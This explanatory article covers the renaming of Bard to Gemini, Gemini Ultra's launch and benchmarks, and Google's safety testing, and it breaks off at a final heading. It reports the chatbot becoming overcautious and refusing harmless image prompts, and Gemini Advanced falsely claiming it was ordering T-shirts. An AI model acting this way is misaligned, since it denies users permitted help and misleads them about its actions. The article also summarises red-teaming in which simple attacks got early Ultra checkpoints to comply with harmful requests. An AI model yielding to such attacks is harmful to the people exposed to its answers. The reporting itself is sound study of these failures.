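# The renaming of Bard to Gemini and the launch of Gemini Ultra, February 2024

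## What were Bard and Gemini Ultra before February 2024?

Gemini is the name of both a Google chatbot and the family of AI models it runs on. Google opened the chatbot to the public in March 2023 under the name Bard and renamed it on 8 February 2024. On the same day, Google released a mobile app and a paid version running on its largest model, Ultra 1.0 (Hsiao, *Bard becomes Gemini*, 2024). Google had announced Ultra nine weeks earlier but delayed its release, saying that safety checks and outside testing had to come first.

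### Bard in 2023

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced Bard on 6 February 2023, a little over two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *An important next step on our AI journey* (Pichai, 2023) described an experimental service that would go to trusted testers first and to the public some weeks later. Bard ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA, a language model that Google had unveiled two years earlier. The smaller model needed much less computing power, so Google could serve more users and collect more feedback. On 21 March, Google opened a waitlist for Bard in the US and the UK.

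Reporters more bluntly attributed the timing to competition. Liedtke (2023), in *Google just opened up a waitlist for its 'Bard' chatbot*, wrote that Google was building Bard to counter Microsoft's early lead. According to Axios' *Google begins public testing of Bard chatbot* (2023), companies were rushing generative AI into their products both to show leadership and to gather feedback. Google's launch post, *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), called Bard an early experiment and acknowledged its faults with an example, a wrong scientific name for the ZZ plant. Google set guardrails, such as a cap on conversation length, but relied on the public to find much of what was still wrong.

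Google changed the technology behind Bard three times in 2023. At the end of March, it moved Bard to PaLM, a more capable model. Pichai had just compared Bard to a "souped-up Civic" in a race against sports cars (The Decoder, *Google Bard gets logic update and more capable language models*). He said the new version was based on PaLM models, but Jack Krawczyk, who led the work on Bard, said only that it incorporated "some of the advances" from PaLM (Search Engine Land, *Google updates Bard to improve math, logic responses*). By 10 May, Bard ran on PaLM 2, and Google ended the waitlist and opened the chatbot to more than 180 countries and territories (Hsiao, 2023, *What's ahead for Bard*). On 6 December, Google switched Bard to a specially tuned version of Gemini Pro for users writing in English in more than 170 countries and territories, with Europe to follow (Hsiao, 2023, *Bard gets its biggest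 upgrade yet with Gemini*).

### The model and the chatbot

Bard kept its name through all these changes because the name referred to the chatbot, not the model behind it. Manyika and Hsiao's *An overview of the Gemini app* describes the chatbot as an interface to a large language model. The model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict which word is likely to come next, such as "jelly" after "peanut butter and". The chatbot is everything Google puts around the model, including the page where people type, the link to Google Search and the safety software.

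Prediction alone does not make a good assistant, so developers train the finished base model further to make it helpful and safe, a stage called post-training. According to Manyika and Hsiao, Google first trains the model on carefully chosen examples of excellent answers (supervised fine-tuning). It then uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers relative to one another, a separate "reward model" learns from those ratings what people prefer, and Google trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A company can post-train the same base model differently for different products, and the resulting models may behave differently.

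A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one point in its training. Testers often have to work on a checkpoint while colleagues are still training the model, so their findings may not hold for the version that customers get.

A safety filter is software around a model that blocks some requests or answers. The Gemini chatbot drafts several answers, checks each against Google's policies, and ranks those that pass. Someone who tests the model alone may therefore see answers that a user of the chatbot never would. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. Staff or outsiders may do it, and they may attack the model alone or the whole product.

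### The announcement of 6 December 2023

Pichai and Hassabis (2023), in *Introducing Gemini*, presented the first Gemini models in three sizes. (Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory.) Nano, the smallest, ran on a phone, the Pixel 8 Pro. Pro, the middle size, went into Bard at once, and developers could use it from 13 December. Ultra was the largest, meant for "highly complex tasks", and the general public could not have it yet. About Ultra, Pichai and Hassabis said the following:

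- Google was completing "extensive trust and safety checks, including red-teaming by trusted external parties".
- It would refine the model further, through fine-tuning and RLHF, before making it broadly available.
- Selected customers, developers, partners and "safety and responsibility experts" would get early access, to experiment and give feedback.
- Developers and business customers in general would get Ultra early in 2024.
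- Also early in 2024, Google would launch Bard Advanced, a version of the chatbot with access to its best models, beginning with Ultra. Hsiao added that trusted testers would try it before more people could.

In a footnote to *Gemini* (2023), the technical report that Google published with the announcement, the Gemini Team also said it planned to add more details to the report before Ultra became generally available. The report's four-page chapter on responsible deployment mostly explains who tests what and when. The chapter's only table of results covers factual accuracy, and the results are for Pro rather than Ultra.

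Most of these promises are about order and timing, so they can be checked against dates. The safety promise is harder to check because Pichai and Hassabis named none of the external parties and gave no standard that Ultra had to meet. The Gemini Team wrote that an internal review council had set evaluation targets in areas such as child safety, but it didn't include the targets. Taken literally, the promise only required Google to finish the checks, whatever the results.

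### The score of 90%

Among Ultra's achievements, Pichai and Hassabis gave the most prominence to its score on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law and physics. They wrote that Ultra, with 90.0%, was the first model to outperform human experts on the test. The Gemini Team reports a more exact score of 90.04% and compares it with 89.8% for human experts, a figure from the benchmark's creators.

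A model's score on such a test depends a good deal on how the testers ask. Usually they put five solved questions in front of the new one and take the model's single answer. For the 90.04% the Gemini Team used a procedure of its own, built on "chains of thought", which are passages of reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. It works like this:

1. The model produces 32 separate chains of thought for the same question, each ending in an answer.
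2. If enough of the 32 agree, the majority answer counts.
3. If too few agree, the testers ignore the chains and take the answer that the model finds most probable without any written reasoning. This is the "greedy" answer.

The team chose the threshold for "enough" separately for each model, using a set of questions reserved for the purpose. If the threshold were 60%, the testers would accept answer C if 24 of the 32 chains gave it, but would use the greedy answer if only 12 did. On questions where the chains disagree, which are presumably the difficult ones, the method therefore uses the answer the model gives without working through the question first. Pichai and Hassabis were thus only half right when they described the method as letting Gemini "think more carefully before answering difficult questions".

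The Gemini Team also ran GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, through the same procedure, and published enough figures to separate the effect of the method from that of the model:

| How the testers asked | Ultra | GPT-4 | Ultra's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% (reported figure) | −2.7 |
| Greedy answer, Google's comparison | 84.0% | 84.2% | −0.2 |
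| 32 chains, no consensus rule | 85.0% | about 87.3% | about −2.3 |
| 32 chains with the consensus rule | 90.04% | 87.29% | +2.75 |

The bottom row is a fair comparison because both models had the same number of attempts and a threshold fitted to them. It shows that Ultra could beat GPT-4 under a procedure Google had devised. The top row shows that GPT-4 was ahead in the usual format, where Ultra was also six points short of the human experts. This result also calls for some caution, because Google took the 86.4% from a published report and did not measure it alongside Ultra's score. In Google's own comparison of greedy answers, the two models were practically level. The Gemini Team's main text compares Ultra's 90.04% with a previous best of 86.4%, which is unreliable because the first score used 32 attempts and a consensus rule and the second used a single attempt.

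The table also shows that Ultra's advantage came from the consensus rule. Writing out 32 chains raised its score one point above that of its greedy answers, and the rule added five more. GPT-4 gained about three points from the chains and nothing further from the rule. Ultra's written reasoning may often have produced wrong answers when it was uncertain, and the rule may have corrected most of them. The claim that Ultra passed human experts depends on the rule, and the margin was about a quarter of a point.

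Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, soon tested GPT-4 with more elaborate prompts on the benchmarks Google had chosen for Ultra. Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* says the work took "just a couple of days". GPT-4 moved back ahead of Ultra on MMLU without a new model being trained, as The Decoder reported in *Microsoft puts GPT-4 ahead of Gemini Ultra again, using Google's own tricks*. Microsoft had used a modified version of Medprompt, a prompting strategy first developed for medical questions.

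Google's broader claim that Ultra set new records on 30 of 32 benchmarks was also incorrect. The 30 include five tests of speech recognition and translation, but Pro set those records, and the Gemini Team states elsewhere in the report that it had not yet evaluated Ultra on audio. Ultra therefore set records on at most 25 of 27 benchmarks. It did not set one on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, where it scored 87.8% against a reported 95.3% for GPT-4. The team found that a hundred extra training steps on web extracts related to that test raised Ultra's score to 96.0%, and concluded that such results are sensitive to what is in the training data.

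Ultra was still a capable model for its time, roughly on a par with GPT-4 by these figures. Later models have long since beaten all these scores. For example, *From Medprompt to o1* reports that OpenAI's o1-preview, without any special prompting, largely outperformed GPT-4 with Medprompt on medical questions.

### The White House commitments

Whether Ultra was ahead of GPT-4 also mattered for the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration announced on 21 July 2023 from Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitments were aimed at frontier models. The text of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), applies its model-specific promises only to models "overall more powerful" than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Google's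 own PaLM 2.

Two of the eight commitments bear on Ultra. In one, the companies promised internal and external red-teaming for all major public releases of new models within that scope, drawing on independent experts. They undertook to give significant attention to these risks:

- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- help with finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- the use of tools, including control of physical systems
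- a model's ability to copy itself
- harm to society, such as bias and discrimination

The commitment sets no date for this work, but the introduction to the text mentions a duty to make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public".

The companies also promised to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope. Each report was to cover the safety evaluations they had carried out, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. For dangerous capabilities, meaning those that could enable large-scale harm, they had to publish only what they could responsibly disclose.

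By Google's own figures, Pro trailed GPT-4 on eight of the nine text benchmarks in the December report, so the White House commitments probably didn't require Google to report on Pro when it put the model into Bard. The case for exempting Ultra was weaker. Its five-example MMLU scores might have supported an argument that it was no stronger than GPT-4, but Google had publicly claimed that it was stronger. The Gemini Team also cited the commitments, writing that outside groups were testing the models in areas that the White House text lists.

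A public release of Ultra would therefore call for a published account of its safety testing, and the footnote in the December report had led readers to expect roughly that. Google could largely decide how full the account would be. The White House text does not require particular tests or appoint anyone to check the reports, and it states that binding obligations would require new laws.

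## What did Google launch on 8 February 2024, and who could use it when?

Google renamed Bard to Gemini on 8 February 2024. It had begun moving Bard to Gemini Pro in all its languages on 1 February, according to *Release updates* (2025), Google's log of changes to the chatbot. Hsiao, the vice president in charge of the chatbot, wrote that Google had always meant Bard to give people direct access to its AI models. Gemini was now Google's most capable family of models, so Google gave the chatbot the same name.

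The news had already leaked when Dylan Roussel, a developer, found an early copy of the log's next entry, which 9to5Google's *Google Bard to become ‘Gemini’ very soon* quoted. The draft was dated 7 February, a day too early, and Android Authority's *Google Bard could get renamed to Gemini in a couple of days* (2024) noted that it gave no price. It was otherwise accurate about the paid version, the Android app, the opening in Canada and the European countries that would not get the app at first.

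Google also dropped the name Duet AI, which it had used for AI features in its business software. Pichai wrote in *The next chapter of our Gemini era* that more than a million people were using Duet AI in Workspace, which includes Gmail and Docs. Duet AI would become Gemini in Workspace and, within weeks, in Google Cloud. "Gemini" could then mean a family of models, a chatbot, a phone app or a set of office tools, and some press reports soon confused them.

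### The free and paid versions

The free Gemini chatbot ran on Pro 1.0 and was available in over 40 languages and more than 230 countries and territories. Bard's name changed that day and its page became tidier, but existing users had the same model as the week before.

People could use Ultra 1.0 only through Gemini Advanced, which was part of a new paid plan called Google One AI Premium. The plan cost $19.99 a month after a two-month free trial. BGR's *Google Bard Is Now Gemini* noted that ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of OpenAI's chatbot, cost the same. The plan also included two terabytes of storage, and Google promised that subscribers would soon be able to use Gemini in Gmail and Docs. Pichai wrote that Google One, a subscription service that mainly sells online storage, was about to pass 100 million subscribers.

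Google launched Gemini Advanced in English in more than 150 countries and territories. It could also reply in the other languages the free chatbot supported, but Google had optimized it only for English.

### The phone app

Android users could get Gemini by downloading its app or accepting an invitation in Google Assistant, the company's older voice assistant. After that, saying "Hey Google" opened Gemini instead of Assistant, as did pressing the power button or swiping from the corner of the screen on some phones. Gemini appeared in a panel on top of whatever was on the screen, so users could ask about an article without leaving the page or ask for a caption for a photo they had just taken.

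Gemini did not yet have all of Assistant's functions. Hsiao listed timers, phone calls and smart-home controls among those that carried over, and wrote that Google was working on more. At first, users also had to press a send button after speaking a command. Li (2024), in *Gemini app rolling out to more countries, being promoted in Assistant*, reported an update on 13 February that submitted voice commands automatically.

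iPhone users got Gemini as a switch inside the Google app, which people mainly use for search. Hsiao gave no reason for this. Li thought it made sense for Google to use a popular app that already contained a news feed and a small browser. Google released a separate iPhone app nine months later.

### The rollout

Most of the dates below come from Google's log. For the first release outside the US, the log has only a plan for "the coming days", so the dates of 13 and 14 February come from Li's report on the wider release and a second report, *Gemini app rolling out Japanese and Korean support, reducing refusals* (Li, 2024). The entry for 15 February is based on Google's announcements that day.

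| Date (2024) | What Google released |
|---|---|
| 8 February | The app in the US, in English, starting with Android |
| 8 February | The chatbot in Canada, on the web only |
| 8 February | Gemini Advanced in more than 150 countries and territories |
| 13 February | The app to all US users in English; the English release elsewhere begins |
| 14 February | Japanese and Korean versions of the app, over several days |
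| 15 February | Ultra 1.0 for some developers; a preview of Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| 21 February | Business plans that include Ultra 1.0 |
| 30 April | The app in more languages, including Spanish and Portuguese |
| 14 May | Gemini 1.5 Pro in Gemini Advanced |
| 5 June | The app in the UK, Switzerland, Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and other European countries |
| 18 June | The app in India, Türkiye, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Sri Lanka |
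| 25 July | Gemini 1.5 Flash in the free chatbot |
| 14 November | A separate iPhone app |

Bard had never been available in Canada, so the website was new there. *Bringing Gemini to Canada* (Krawczyk, 2024) said the website was available in English and French, with Gemini Advanced at 26.99 Canadian dollars a month, and that the app was "coming soon". The log has no separate date for the Canadian app, which may have arrived with the wider English release.

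The first app release left out the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Google gave no reason in the log. The exclusion applied only to the app, so Europeans could still use the chatbot on the web. It lasted 118 days for the countries that Google named on 5 June. BGR also reported that the EU was part of the 150-country release. BGR applied that figure to the app, but in Hsiao's post it refers to Gemini Advanced.

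On 12 February, a day before the release outside the US began, SamMobile (2024) reported that people in Asia and Europe were already using Gemini on Android phones. Some of them had installed the app from a file instead of Google's store. Zee News' *Google Gemini Chatbot Now Available In Over 150 Countries* listed India in the first wider release, although Google dates the app's launch there to 18 June. Early press reports therefore don't reliably show where Google officially offered the app.

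### Was it the "most preferred chatbot"?

Google made two main claims about Ultra's quality on launch day. Pichai repeated that the model had outperformed human experts on MMLU. The Associated Press, in Fortune (2024), exaggerated this into a prediction that the technology would outthink even the smartest people on many complex topics. Hsiao made a new claim that, in blind evaluations with "our third-party raters", Gemini Advanced was now the most preferred chatbot compared to "leading alternatives".

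In a blind evaluation, raters compare answers to the same prompt without knowing which chatbot wrote them. This is a reasonable way to compare chatbots because it measures whether people like the answers, but the result depends on the raters, the prompts and the rivals included. Hsiao disclosed none of these, nor the number of ratings or the margin of victory. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Good Is Google Gemini Advanced?* compared Google's test to the LMSYS arena, a public website where visitors vote on answers from unnamed models, but objected that Google's version had "no transparency". The arena had no score for Gemini Advanced yet, so nobody could use it to check the claim that day.

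The updated technical report, *Gemini*, contains some blind ratings, but its chapter on post-training compares Google's chatbots only with one another, not with GPT-4. The Gemini Team converted each rating to a number between −1.5 and 1.5, with zero meaning no preference, and averaged them. On an internal set of coding prompts, Gemini Advanced scored 0.13 against the free chatbot, which used Pro. The free chatbot scored 0.19 against the September 2023 version of Bard. Raters thus preferred Ultra's code to Pro's, though by less than a tenth of the maximum possible score.

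The team also measured how well the chatbots follow complicated requests. A prompt might ask for a certain length, a certain format and several specific points, and some prompts in the test contained dozens of such instructions. Human raters went through the list and marked whether the answer had followed each one:

| | Bard's older model, PaLM 2 | Gemini with Pro | Gemini Advanced with Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
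| Single instructions followed | 59.5% | 77.8% | 87.4% |
| Prompts followed in full | 25.5% | 38.5% | 54.1% |

The bottom row is lower because an answer that misses even one instruction counts as a failure. If a model follows each instruction 87.4% of the time, and its misses are independent, it will follow all the instructions in a five-instruction prompt only about half the time. The improvement over Pro is well outside the stated margins of error, which are under four points. A subscriber who gave Gemini Advanced a demanding request could still expect it to miss something nearly half the time, although the test prompts were deliberately difficult. Because the test set is internal, outsiders cannot rerun it or try other companies' chatbots on it.

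Independent reviewers mostly judged Gemini Advanced to be about as good as GPT-4 or somewhat worse. Ethan Mollick, who had early access for over a month, had the most time with it. In *Google's Gemini Advanced*, published on One Useful Thing, he called it "clearly a GPT-4 class model" that did not obviously beat GPT-4. He found Gemini better at explaining things and at working with images and search, and GPT-4 better at using code and at some hard verbal tasks, such as writing a sestina. Both made things up, and Gemini Advanced at one point insisted that it was ordering him T-shirts, which it could not do. Mollick wrote that he took no payment from AI companies and did not show them his drafts.

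Understanding AI's *Gemini Advanced is not that advanced* was harsher. One of its tests was a seesaw puzzle in which Alice weighs twice as much as Arthur, but Arthur sits three times as far from the pivot. Turning force is weight times distance, so Arthur's is three to Alice's two, and the seesaw tips toward him. Gemini Advanced got this wrong in all four attempts, sometimes after stating the distances correctly, while ChatGPT consistently got it right.

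Reporters at larger outlets were lukewarm too. SFist's *The Reviews Are Rolling In for Google's New Chatbot Gemini* (2024) quoted Emilia David of The Verge, who thought Gemini Advanced was much better than the free version but found that it gave made-up restaurant addresses. Kyle Wiggers of TechCrunch thought $20 a month was "a big ask".

Some of the disagreement probably comes from what people asked. The Algorithmic Bridge found social media full of disappointed users within hours of the launch, many of whom had a favorite trick question for testing chatbots. It also suggested that satisfied users had less reason to post. *The Third Gemini* was written by someone who used Gemini Advanced by default for most queries, mostly simple ones, and had not tried to make it fail. If Google's raters also used everyday prompts, they might well have liked Gemini Advanced best. That would reconcile Hsiao's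 claim with the reviews, but without the prompts this is a guess.

Reviewers also could not be certain which model they were testing. According to Google's help page, as quoted by a reader of The Algorithmic Bridge, Gemini Advanced might "occasionally route certain prompts to other models". A bad answer may therefore not have come from Ultra.

### How long Ultra lasted

On 15 February, a week after the launch, Google announced Ultra's likely successor in *Our next-generation model*, where Pichai and Hassabis also wrote that developers and Cloud customers could start building with Ultra that day. Google's developer blog described narrower access, saying that Ultra "continues to roll out to select developers and partners" in AI Studio, a web tool for trying out models (Google, 2024). By mid-February, Google had therefore only partly kept its December promise to developers, at least in AI Studio.

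The successor was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a mid-sized model that Pichai described as having "comparable quality to 1.0 Ultra, while using less compute". It was a "mixture of experts", a network divided into smaller parts, which saves computing power by running only the most relevant parts for a given input. On the benchmarks Google used in development, 1.5 Pro beat 1.0 Pro 87% of the time and performed at a broadly similar level to Ultra. Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind told a press briefing that the new model was "as capable as" Ultra, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google announces Gemini 1.5 for developers to experiment on* (2024).

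Gemini 1.5 Pro could also take in up to a million tokens (the pieces into which a model divides its input) at once, or over 700,000 words, compared with 32,000 tokens for Gemini 1.0. SFist listed the new capacity among the features of Gemini Advanced, but subscribers did not have it yet, because Google was offering 1.5 Pro only to a limited group of developers and business customers. New subscribers were using the model Google called its "most capable", which the cheaper 1.5 Pro had already matched.

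Gemini Advanced subscribers outside India got 1.5 Pro on 14 May, when Hsiao (2024), in *Get more done with Gemini*, announced it in over 35 languages. Subscribers in India got it on 18 June. Google did not state in its log that it was withdrawing Ultra. On 23 May, however, it called 1.5 Pro its most capable widely available model, and its later log entries on Gemini Advanced mention only 1.5 Pro and newer models. Ultra therefore probably stopped being the main model behind Gemini Advanced on or soon after 14 May, 96 days after the launch. Someone outside India who took the free trial on the first day would have paid for only about five weeks of Ultra before 1.5 Pro arrived. The free chatbot used Pro 1.0 until Google introduced 1.5 Flash there on 25 July.

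The name "Gemini Advanced" lasted about a year longer than the model. Google was still using it in March 2025, but by the time the company introduced a $250 subscription called AI Ultra that May, the $20 plan was called AI Pro, as TechSpot reported. "Ultra", previously the name of a model, was now the name of a price tier. The chatbot is still called Gemini.

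## How did Google test Gemini for harmful answers, and what did the tests leave out?

On launch day, Hsiao wrote that Google had conducted "extensive trust and safety checks, including external red-teaming" before releasing Gemini Advanced. The wording closely follows Google's December promise. Hsiao did not name any tests or give results, but pointed readers to the updated technical report, *Gemini*.

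The updated chapter on responsible deployment is several times as long as the December version. It adds findings on harmful content and bias, a description of red-teaming, and figures on how many people tried out Gemini Advanced. It also covers dangerous capabilities and testing by outsiders. Google kept revising the report after launch day, and one version dates from April 2024, so a few of these details may have been added later.

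One thing disappeared. The updated chapter doesn't mention the internal council's evaluation targets, so readers can't tell whether Ultra met them.

### Training the models to avoid harm

Ordinary post-training covers requests of every kind. Safety training concentrates on the small share of requests that would probably draw a harmful answer from an unprotected model. According to the updated version of *Gemini*, Google did this both for the chatbot's version of Ultra and for Gemini API Ultra, the version for developers:

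1. Staff listed about 20 types of harm, such as hate speech, medical advice with no sound basis and suggestions of dangerous behavior.
2. They collected prompts likely to provoke each type. Policy experts and engineers wrote some after watching models fail, a language model wrote others from instructions and keywords, and automated red-teaming found more.
3. They assembled safe and helpful answers to these prompts and trained the model to imitate them. People supplied some of the answers. For the rest, Google gave a language model a version of its content policy and had it revise draft answers and choose between them.
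4. People rated answers to harmful prompts, and Google added these ratings to the data for the reward model, which then steered the final training.

The third step is loosely based on Constitutional AI, a method that uses a written set of principles to replace part of the work of human raters. Google used different policy text for different harms, such as text encouraging the model not to take sides on elections and similar controversies. The method lets a company produce many examples quickly when users discover a new kind of attack.

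Google's team found that text-only safety training examples did little against harmful prompts that combined text with a picture, so it had to build a separate set of examples for those prompts.

Refusals were another difficulty, because a model that refuses every request gives no harmful answers but is useless. In December, the team wrote that its method had fixed most of the text harms it had identified in Pro "without any perceptible decrease on response helpfulness". The updated chapter contains no such claim about Ultra and no figure for how often either model refuses harmless requests.

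In the chapter's one worked example, a user asks for a credible-looking web page stating that the Earth is flat. An older Bard, running on PaLM 2, writes it. Gemini with Pro does not write the page. It calls the idea "ethically questionable", recommends scientific sources and advises the user to label any satire clearly. Google describes the second answer as "safer and more helpful". It is arguably safer, but someone who wanted the page for a joke might not find it more helpful.

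### The model and the product

Google tested both the models on their own and the finished chatbot. For the content-safety tests on the models, the team left out the safety filters to see how the model itself behaved. The filters can make the product safer than the model, but the product can also be less safe, since it may contain extra instructions or other models that tests of the language model don't cover.

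Google ran its policy tests on every post-trained version of Gemini that it released in its products. Developers used one set of tests to improve the models. People outside the development team ran a second set, called assurance evaluations. They withheld the test data and shared only general findings, to keep the developers from tuning the models to those tests.

For text, Google built a single collection of prompts and split it between the developers' tests and the assurance tests. The assurance half could show whether developers had tuned a model too closely to their own half, but neither half would test for a kind of failure that nobody had thought of.

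A Google DeepMind team assessed the risks and benefits of each model, and the laboratory's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed those assessments. Google's AI Principles team separately assessed products, including Gemini Advanced, before launch. For Gemini API Ultra, the product review led to further tests on business data and to safety filters that are on by default. For Gemini Advanced, the measures the Gemini team lists beyond content safety are mostly notices, such as a reminder to double-check answers, plus channels for feedback. The Gemini team does not describe any case in which a reviewer delayed a release.

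### What the tests found

Most of the published findings concern the Gemini API models rather than the versions Google trained for the chatbot. The content-safety tests covered three kinds of input:

| Input | Source of the prompts | Weak areas |
|---|---|---|
| Text, in 12 languages | A language model, working from examples that human testers had checked | Medical advice and harassment |
| Images with questions | Experienced content moderators | Captions that broke Google's policies |
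| Video | A group of more than 1,000 Google employees in 39 countries and regions | Hate and dangerous content |

For text, the team wrote that violations had fallen over time and that Ultra and Pro had similar safety profiles. For images, it reported "notable improvements" after adding the special training. Some video failures came from models inventing things the video did not show. The team did not give a violation rate for any of these findings.

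Google did report a numerical result for bias, using BBQ (Bias Benchmark in QA), which tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it answers questions. For example, a question might mention an old man and a young man and ask which is forgetful, without giving enough information to tell. Scores range from −1, for answers that always go against the stereotype, to 1, for answers that always follow it. The Gemini models' average stayed close to zero.

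The result is good, but the test is weak. The team noted that models as capable as these quickly reach about 99% accuracy on most such benchmarks, which makes it hard to tell which model is better. An average near zero can also hide stereotypes about one group if the model leans against stereotypes about another. The team called for new measures that go beyond common stereotypes and a binary view of gender.

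During pre-training, Google had the models continue harmless passages, and an automatic scorer gave the resulting text an average toxicity of about 6%. This was before any safety training, so the figure does not describe the models that customers got.

The team also checked how the models describe people in pictures. Captions were about equally good across skin tones and gender appearances, but the models did worse on images from poorer regions and from outside North America and Europe. When asked, the models also guessed at things a picture cannot show, such as a person's level of education. The team did not find that these guesses were consistently worse for any one group.

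Google's least favorable findings came from red-teaming, in which it attacked a December 2023 checkpoint of Gemini API Ultra. It imitated attackers ranging from a determined amateur with a few hours available to someone able to retrain a model. The chapter reports, in one general sentence, that simple attacks worked on early versions, which complied with requests involving violence, self-harm and dangerous substances. The team wrote that it had used this finding to fix later models, but did not report how often the attacks succeeded before or after the fixes.

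A more structured exercise tested whether failures affected some demographic groups more than others. It revealed weaknesses across the policy areas even when testers applied little pressure, and a larger share of attacks succeeded when they pushed hard. Google was still working on fixes when it reported the results.

### The figures for Gemini Advanced

For Gemini Advanced, Google mostly published how much testing it did. The updated version of *Gemini* gives these figures:

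- 164 Google testers, from 65 offices in 24 countries, submitted more than 1,400 queries or conversations.
- Safety evaluations produced more than 100,000 ratings across all policies.
- Tens of thousands of employees tried the product in the first 14 hours of an internal trial, sending 100,000 queries or conversations.
- Google collected more than 190 survey responses from that trial and held 11 interviews.

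The 164 testers, many of whom must have known the policies well, submitted about nine queries or conversations each. The staff trial had many more participants, but at most about five queries or conversations per person in those 14 hours, and fewer than one participant in a hundred answered the survey. Google also tested the chatbot's tone and its neutrality on sensitive topics, but again gave no results.

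The chapter doesn't report how many of the 100,000 ratings recorded a violation or how many of the 1,400 conversations had problems, so readers can't tell whether one harmful prompt in ten drew a harmful answer or one in ten thousand. Google must have had at least rough estimates, since it used the results to improve the product.

Some details are reasonable to keep private because a list of successful attacks would help attackers, but an overall failure rate would help them very little. The same report includes margins of error for how well Gemini Advanced follows instructions, so Google was willing to publish precise results about quality.

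### The images of people

On 1 February, a week before the renaming, Google added free image generation to Bard, available in English in most countries. Google's *Bard’s latest updates* listed guardrails against violent, offensive and sexually explicit pictures, and filters meant to prevent images of named people.

The pictures came from Imagen 2, a separate image model, not from Ultra or Pro. The technical report states that Gemini models can "natively output images", but Google did not use that ability here. Google had also tested Imagen 2. *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2*, which the company published the same day, mentions "extensive adversarial testing and red teaming" to find harmful and problematic content.

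Around 20 February, users began posting strange results on X. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* that the chatbot sometimes declined to depict white people, and that it put women or people of color into pictures of Vikings, Nazis and the Pope. It also declined requests for some historical subjects, including Tiananmen Square, according to WSVN's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*. Google had paused the image feature by 22 February, two weeks after Hsiao's statement about extensive checks, according to Morris (2024) in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*.

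The next day, Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, apologized in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* and described two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users around the world might ask for a picture of football players, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan wrote that Google had turned off only the generation of images of people and would do "extensive testing" before turning it back on.

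The tuning probably changed the user's request before it reached Imagen 2. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* describes the chatbot as adding its own interpretation to a request before sending it to the image model, and attributes the fault to that step. Google had not confirmed that the chatbot added hidden instructions. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* likewise attributes the problem to changes to the prompts, which Google had made to counter the stereotypes that image models tend to reproduce. If so, the chatbot may have turned a request for a Viking into one for a diverse group of Vikings, which Imagen 2 then drew.

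On 27 February, Pichai told staff in a memo, which Albergotti published in full, that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias". He promised changes including better launch processes, evaluations and red-teaming. The memo covered written answers as well as pictures. In one written answer that caused an outcry, the chatbot had equated Elon Musk's influence on society with Adolf Hitler's.

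### Why the tests missed it

The tests in the updated report covered text, image and video inputs, but every output was text, so they could not have found the problem with generated pictures. The chapter does not mention Imagen 2 or any test of generated pictures. Some of the staff who tried Gemini Advanced may have asked for images, since the trial covered the product's functions as well as its policies, but Google reported nothing about this.

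Google cofounder Sergey Brin said that the company had "definitely messed up" and that it was "mostly due to not thorough testing", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the image-generation feature went through several internal reviews, but that Google did not test all the ways it might produce unexpected results, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls inaccurate Gemini responses ‘unacceptable,’ promises fix* (2024). Pichai's promises also suggest that the testing was inadequate. An ordinary request for a picture of the Pope could expose the fault.

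The failure arguably lay outside what Google was testing for. Its tests looked for content that broke a policy, such as violence, hate or sexual material, and a picture of a Black Viking breaks none of those policies. Google's guidelines even called for "content that reflects our global user base", so the picture might have counted as a success in a test for bias. Testing Imagen 2 alone would have missed the problem if instructions added by the chatbot caused it. Albergotti similarly attributed the error to the guardrails on top of the models and called it a failed attempt to reduce bias. Raghavan's remark that the model grew more cautious "over time" suggests that some of the refusals may have started after the tests.

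This second account explains how the mistake happened, but it doesn't excuse the testing, because Google chose what to test. The company had deliberately changed how the feature depicted people, and an obvious check was to try requests where the change should have no effect. It is harder to argue that the written answers fell outside the tests, because Google had evaluated neutrality on sensitive topics, and the comparison of Musk with Hitler is clearly one. Without the results, nobody outside Google can tell whether the evaluations missed the problem or Google knew about it and released the model anyway.

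Staffing may be part of the explanation, but the evidence is thin. According to *Google trims jobs in trust and safety* (2024), a Bloomberg report in The Star, Google was cutting fewer than 10 jobs from a trust and safety group of about 250. The report came after the pause, and the group's members working directly on Gemini were spared, so the cuts can hardly have caused the failure. More relevantly, some of the people responsible for safety and accuracy had felt disempowered over the previous year, as Google sped up its releases to keep pace with OpenAI. After the pause, a manager asked for volunteers to stand by at weekends for "rapid adversarial testing on high priority topics". Google said the cuts were part of a reorganization that would eventually let it add trust and safety jobs.

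### The return of the feature

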